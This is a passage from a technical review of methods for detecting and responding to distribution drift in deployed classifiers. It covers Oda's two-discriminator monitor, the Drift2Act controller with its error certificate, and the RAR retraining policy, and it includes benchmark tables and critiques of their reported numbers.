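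In the earlier example of six equally common inputs, the labels of x = 1 and x = 6 changed but the error rate stayed the same. The first discriminator can only guess, so its cross-entropy is 0.69. The second can identify the window with certainty when x is 1 or 6, which lowers its cross-entropy to 0.46. The relation term is the difference, 0.23, which is a third of ln 2 because a third of the labels changed. Oda (2026) proves in *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* that this proportion holds whenever the labels are noise-free and the inputs stay the same.

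With noisy labels, the relation term measures how much the label probabilities changed, not how many predictions should change. In case (b) of the worked example, where the curve flattens and no prediction should change at a threshold of 1/2, the term is about 0.037. In case (c) with the original inputs, where 19% of predictions should change, the term is only about 0.018. The monitor correctly classifies both as real drift, but retraining can improve the predicted labels only in case (c).

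### What the discriminators can get wrong

Oda shows that a more obvious test, training a model on each window and testing it on the other, is unreliable. In a simulation where the inputs moved apart but the relation stayed fixed, this test's score rose from 0.001 to 0.346 because each model had to predict in a region where it had no training data. The estimated relation term stayed within 0.002 of zero.

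Errors in the discriminators can raise the estimate above the true relation term by at most the first discriminator's excess loss (its loss above the lowest achievable), and lower it by at most the second's. A false verdict of real drift therefore requires a poor first discriminator. Oda constructed such a case, in which only the spread of the inputs changed. A linear discriminator couldn't detect this change from X alone, but the label indicated how far an input was from the centre, so adding it helped. The estimate was 0.024, although the true value was zero. With boosted decision trees, the estimate was −0.003.

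The theorems on testing P(Y|X) apply here too, so the discriminators could still misclassify a shift in the twentieth decimal place of the inputs as real drift.

### Three verdicts

Each time a new block of data arrives, the monitor compares a sliding window of recent data with a reference window from soon after deployment. When it detects a change, it returns one of three verdicts.

- Real: the relation term is statistically significant and above a set minimum. This verdict applies even if the inputs have moved too.
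- Virtual: only the input term has crossed its threshold.
- Incomparable: the input term is above 0.9 ln 2, so the two windows barely overlap.

The third verdict is needed because the two terms together can't exceed ln 2. If the input term is 0.9 ln 2, the relation term is at most 0.07, even if every label has changed. If the inputs in the two windows don't overlap at all, the first discriminator already identifies every example's window, so the label adds nothing and the relation term is zero whatever happened to the labels. When the input term is this large, a relation term near zero doesn't show that the relation is intact. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* avoids the problem by assuming that both input distributions cover the same region. Oda instead advises the operator to collect data or reset the reference window.

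For one normally distributed feature with a constant spread, the windows reach the 0.9 ln 2 ceiling when their means are nearly four standard deviations apart. With 100 independent features, a shift of about 0.4 standard deviations in each is enough, so data with many features can become incomparable even when no single feature shifts much.

*A Shared Encoder Is Not a Shared Task* (Oda, 2026) shows this happening with photographs from CIFAR-100. Oda rotated the photographs by 15 to 60 degrees and computed their representations with a fixed, pretrained network. The input term rose to about 0.99 ln 2, partly because rotating by these angles leaves traces in the pixels. A rotation of 90 degrees, which leaves no such traces, gave only 0.48 ln 2. A person can see that a rotated photograph of a bicycle still shows a bicycle, but the data from the two windows can't establish it.

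### The benchmark

Oda tested the monitor on four families of synthetic stream, each with 20,000 points and ten random seeds. The SEA and STAGGER streams had real drift at point 10,000, a third family had virtual drift at the same point, and the fourth never changed. The table compares the monitor with several others, including Page–Hinkley, which is an error-rate detector, and D3. D3 trains a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones, which is similar to using the first discriminator alone.

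| Detector | False-alarm rate | Missed drifts | Delay in examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 18% | 60% on SEA | 56–5,320 |
| DDM | 65% | 5% | 21–660 |
| Page–Hinkley | 13% | 5% | 90–690 |
| D3 | 0% | all real drifts | 1,000 |
| WATCH | 20% | 60% on SEA | 34–5,506 |
| Two-axis monitor | 0% | none | 500–1,650 |

The two-axis monitor also identified the type of every drift correctly. Oda scored the error-rate detectors as if every alarm meant "real" and D3 as if every alarm meant "virtual", which guaranteed that each detector would be right about half the time. DDM gave false alarms on the unchanging streams at every setting, and Page–Hinkley avoided them only at a threshold that missed every SEA drift.

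There were no false alarms in 40 runs, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9%. The benchmark also never tests the incomparable verdict. Moving that verdict's ceiling to 0.8 or 0.95 ln 2 changed no decisions, because the input shifts in these streams were too mild to come near it.

WATCH was much faster on sharp changes. Besides detecting drift quickly on STAGGER, it found the virtual drifts within 55 to 103 examples because it updates after every example instead of waiting for a block. But it missed three of five SEA drifts and took 821 and 5,506 examples to find the other two. It also raised a false alarm on two of five unchanging streams at every threshold tried.

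These results come from Oda's re-implementation of WATCH, and they may reflect its density-ratio estimator more than the method itself. Oda used logistic regression, the estimator that caused a needless alarm in one of Prinster and colleagues' own demonstrations. The benchmark also does not score WATCH's ability to adapt its prediction intervals to mild shifts.

Oda's one test on recorded data used INSECTS, a stream of sensor readings with five documented changes linked to temperature. The monitor classified every change as mixed, with an input term between 0.26 and 0.31 and a relation term between 0.13 and 0.24. It also detected nearly the same relation in the first, third and sixth segments, with a relation term of at most 0.03 for each pair. An operator who had saved the model from the first segment could therefore have reused it. These results are more informative than an alarm, but they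 come from a single stream, and nobody knows the true size of either term in it.

The relation term can also reveal a change of labelling policy. Oda swapped two easily confused labels in part of the Forest Cover Type data, affecting 22% of examples. The inputs stayed the same, so no input monitor could have detected the change, but the relation term rose to nine standard errors above zero.

### Does the diagnosis improve the response?

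In another experiment, Oda compared policies for responding to an alarm. The typed policy retrains on the recent window after a real drift, keeps the model after a virtual drift, and collects data if the windows are incomparable. The table shows each policy's accuracy on three kinds of stream and the number of labels it used for retraining on the virtual-drift stream.

| Policy | SEA | STAGGER | Virtual drift | Labels, virtual drift |
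|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never adapt | 0.867 | 0.604 | 0.894 | 0 |
| Always retrain | 0.917 | 0.862 | 0.896 | 2,000 |
| Retrain once at the known change | 0.923 | 0.846 | 0.894 | 0 |
| Typed | 0.917 | 0.862 | 0.894 | 0 |

On STAGGER, retraining raised accuracy by 25.8 percentage points. On the virtual stream, it used 2,000 labels and raised accuracy only from 0.894 to 0.896. Even over all 20,000 points, that is about 40 more correct predictions, or one for every 50 labels. The typed policy retrained on STAGGER but not on the virtual stream.

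The count covers only retraining, so the saving is smaller than it looks if labels are expensive. The monitor needs labels for the recent window to compute the relation term, whether or not the model is retrained. Oda proves that the model's own predictions can't replace these labels. X fully determines a prediction, so a relation term computed from predictions would be zero after any drift.

A more serious problem is that the experiment covers only virtual drift that leaves the deployed model nearly as good as a retrained one. Oda's reason for keeping the model is that it is still correct for each input, which is true only where the learned boundary matches the true one. When the crop classifier moves to the wet district, the input term is about 0.34, half its maximum, and the relation term is zero. The monitor would correctly report virtual drift, but the typed policy would then keep the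 failing model instead of refitting it with importance weights.

Oda's list of responses recommends reweighting or recalibration after virtual drift. But on all three streams in the experiment, the "always reweight" policy had the same accuracy as never adapting, because it left the deployed model unchanged. So the experiment gives no evidence on whether refitting with weights helps. An operator could avoid the crop classifier's failure by checking the model's error rate on the labels already collected for the monitor before deciding to keep the model.

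### Late labels and borderline cases

When labels arrive late, the monitor detects real drift later by the same number of examples. In Oda's test, it detected real drift after 1,300 examples when labels arrived immediately, 2,300 when they were 1,000 examples late, and 3,300 when they were 2,000 late. Late labels did not affect the detection of virtual drift, because the input term needs no labels.

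This test used streams with one type of drift at a time. If both types occur together and labels are late, the input term will cross its threshold first, and the monitor will report virtual drift and reset its reference window to data from after the change. Once the labels arrive, both windows may contain the new relation between inputs and labels, and the real drift could go unreported. An operator with late labels should keep the old reference window until the labels arrive.

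Checking the terms after every block creates the same repeated-testing problem that WATCH has to solve. *Evidence Before Expansion* (Oda, 2026) replaces the repeated tests with imaginary bets, like those in WATCH, on the difference between the two discriminators' losses. One bettor wins if the relation term is above a level τ, and another wins if it is below 3τ. The system defers its decision until one of them has won enough. In borderline cases, ordinary repeated testing reached a verdict in 64% of runs, and the verdict was close to random. Valid sequential methods deferred 90% to 97% of these cases but took about twice as long to decide the clear ones.

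More data of the same kind will eventually settle a deferred case, but a verdict of "incomparable" means the windows don't overlap, so the operator needs data from a region that both the old and the new relation cover.

The false-alarm guarantee applies to the difference between the losses the discriminators actually achieve, not to the true relation term, so a poor first discriminator is still a risk.

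### The Drift-to-Action controller

*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) presents Drift2Act, a controller that can choose a response before the diagnosis is firm. It keeps a probability for each of four states (no drift, virtual drift, real drift, and drift confined to a subgroup) and chooses the action with the best expected result under a limited budget.

Most of its evidence needs no labels. It measures how far the representations have moved, how well a discriminator can separate old ones from new, whether the model's predictions have become less certain, and whether any subgroup has shifted. A fifth signal, the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy, uses labels that arrive late. A simple classifier converts the five signals, z, into probabilities q(d|z) for each state d. The controller combines them with its previous belief:

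new belief in d ∝ q(d|z) × Σ T(d′,d) × old belief in d′,

where the sum runs over every state d′, and T(d′,d) is the probability of moving from state d′ to state d in one step.

Lamaakal and colleagues used simulated drifts to estimate each action's benefit in advance. A gain of 1 in the table means the error rate after 150 steps is ten percentage points lower than if the controller had done nothing.

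| Action | Cost | Gain, virtual drift | Gain, real drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibrate | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Test-time adaptation | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Request labels | 0.05 each | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Retrain | 12.0 | 0.85 | 1.05 |
| Return to an earlier model | 1.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Abstain | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

For each action, the controller averages the gains under virtual and real drift, weighted by the probability of each, then subtracts the weighted cost and a penalty if the action would probably leave the model unsafe. If virtual drift has a probability of 80% and real drift 20%, the expected gain is 0.62 for test-time adaptation and 0.35 for requesting labels. With the probabilities reversed, the gains are 0.38 and 0.65. The preferred action can therefore change well before the probability of either type approaches 100%.

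However, the belief in real drift has a weak basis. In two of the three main datasets, the simulated real drift permutes the labels and leaves the images unchanged. Every label-free signal then looks the same as with no drift, so only the late confidence signal can reveal the change. It is also unclear why test-time adaptation should have a gain of 0.30 here, since the unlabelled images contain no information about the new labels.

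### A certificate that doesn't depend on the diagnosis

A wrong belief is less dangerous because Drift2Act also checks the model's risk directly. At each step, it draws n examples at random from a window of 1,024 recent ones, obtains their labels and computes the error rate R̂. The certificate is an upper bound on the error rate over the whole window:

U = R̂ + √[ln(π²n² / 6δ_t) / (2n)], with δ_t = 6δ / (π²t²).

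With δ at 0.05 and uniform sampling, the probability is at least 95% that the bound holds at all steps t simultaneously, for any type of drift. If U is at most 0.20, the model keeps making predictions and the controller may only do nothing, recalibrate, adapt or request labels. If U is higher, the system abstains and schedules either retraining or a return to an earlier model.

The table gives the number of steps on which the prediction error rate exceeded 20%, with the recovery time and total cost for Camelyon17. DomainNet contains objects in different visual styles, such as sketches and photographs. The third stream adds artificial drift to CIFAR images.

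| Method | Camelyon17 | DomainNet | CIFAR | Recovery, Camelyon17 | Cost, Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms only | 46 | 63 | 52 | 210 steps | 3.2 |
| Constant test-time adaptation | 3 | 6 | 4 | 74 | 58.0 |
| Scheduled retraining | 9 | 14 | 10 | 96 | 41.5 |
| Drift2Act without certificate | 7 | 11 | 8 | 98 | 18.7 |
| Drift2Act | 0 | 1 | 0 | 62 | 24.6 |

Lamaakal and colleagues also replaced the belief over drift types with a single drift score. Unsafe steps rose from 0 to 4 on Camelyon17 and from 1 to 6 on DomainNet, and recovery on Camelyon17 took 90 steps instead of 62. This is direct evidence that even an uncertain diagnosis can improve the choice of action. Removing the certificate's control over predictions did more damage, raising unsafe steps to 6 on Camelyon17 and 9 on DomainNet.

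Some of the numbers are hard to reconcile with the method as described. The controller requests at most 64 labels at a time. With n = 64, the second part of the certificate is about 0.31 at the first step and grows later, so U would exceed 0.20 even if the sample contained no errors. Certifying an error-free sample at the first step would take at least 180 labels. Either the system pools labels from several requests or it should have abstained almost all the time. The total cost of constant adaptation on Camelyon17 is also hard to reconcile with its cost of 1 unit per step. Recovery with alarms alone took 210 steps on that stream, so the total should be at least 210, but it is given as 58.

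Abstention also makes the safety results hard to interpret. When the system abstains, unsafe steps count only errors on the inputs it still classifies. Lamaakal and colleagues don't report how often each method abstained, so part of Drift2Act's advantage may come from handing more hard cases to people.

### When simple retraining is good enough

In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) tested another graduated policy, RAR, on eight recorded streams and five with artificial changes. RAR retrains only if a detector has found drift, enough labels have arrived and accuracy has fallen by a set amount. Otherwise it alerts the operator. It first tries each new model on a fifth of the traffic and restores the old one if the new one does worse.

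Each policy's score was its number of correct predictions minus a penalty for its actions. When retraining was penalized as much as one wrong prediction, retraining on a schedule or after every detector alarm scored highest on all 13 streams, at worst tying with doing nothing. When retraining was penalized as much as 100 wrong predictions, RAR beat alarm-triggered retraining on five streams and scheduled retraining on six. Being cautious about retraining had no clear advantage even when the inputs were corrupted and retraining should have been a mistake. On a stream built to test this, RAR restored old models but scored lower than the policies that simply retrained.

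RAR doesn't separate changes in P(X) from changes in P(Y|X), so these results don't test Oda's diagnosis. They do show that the value of choosing a response carefully depends on the resources a needless retraining uses. In Oda's virtual stream, it used 2,000 labels. For an operator with free labels and a model that trains in seconds, retraining after every alarm would have required almost no money or time and gained 0.2 percentage points.
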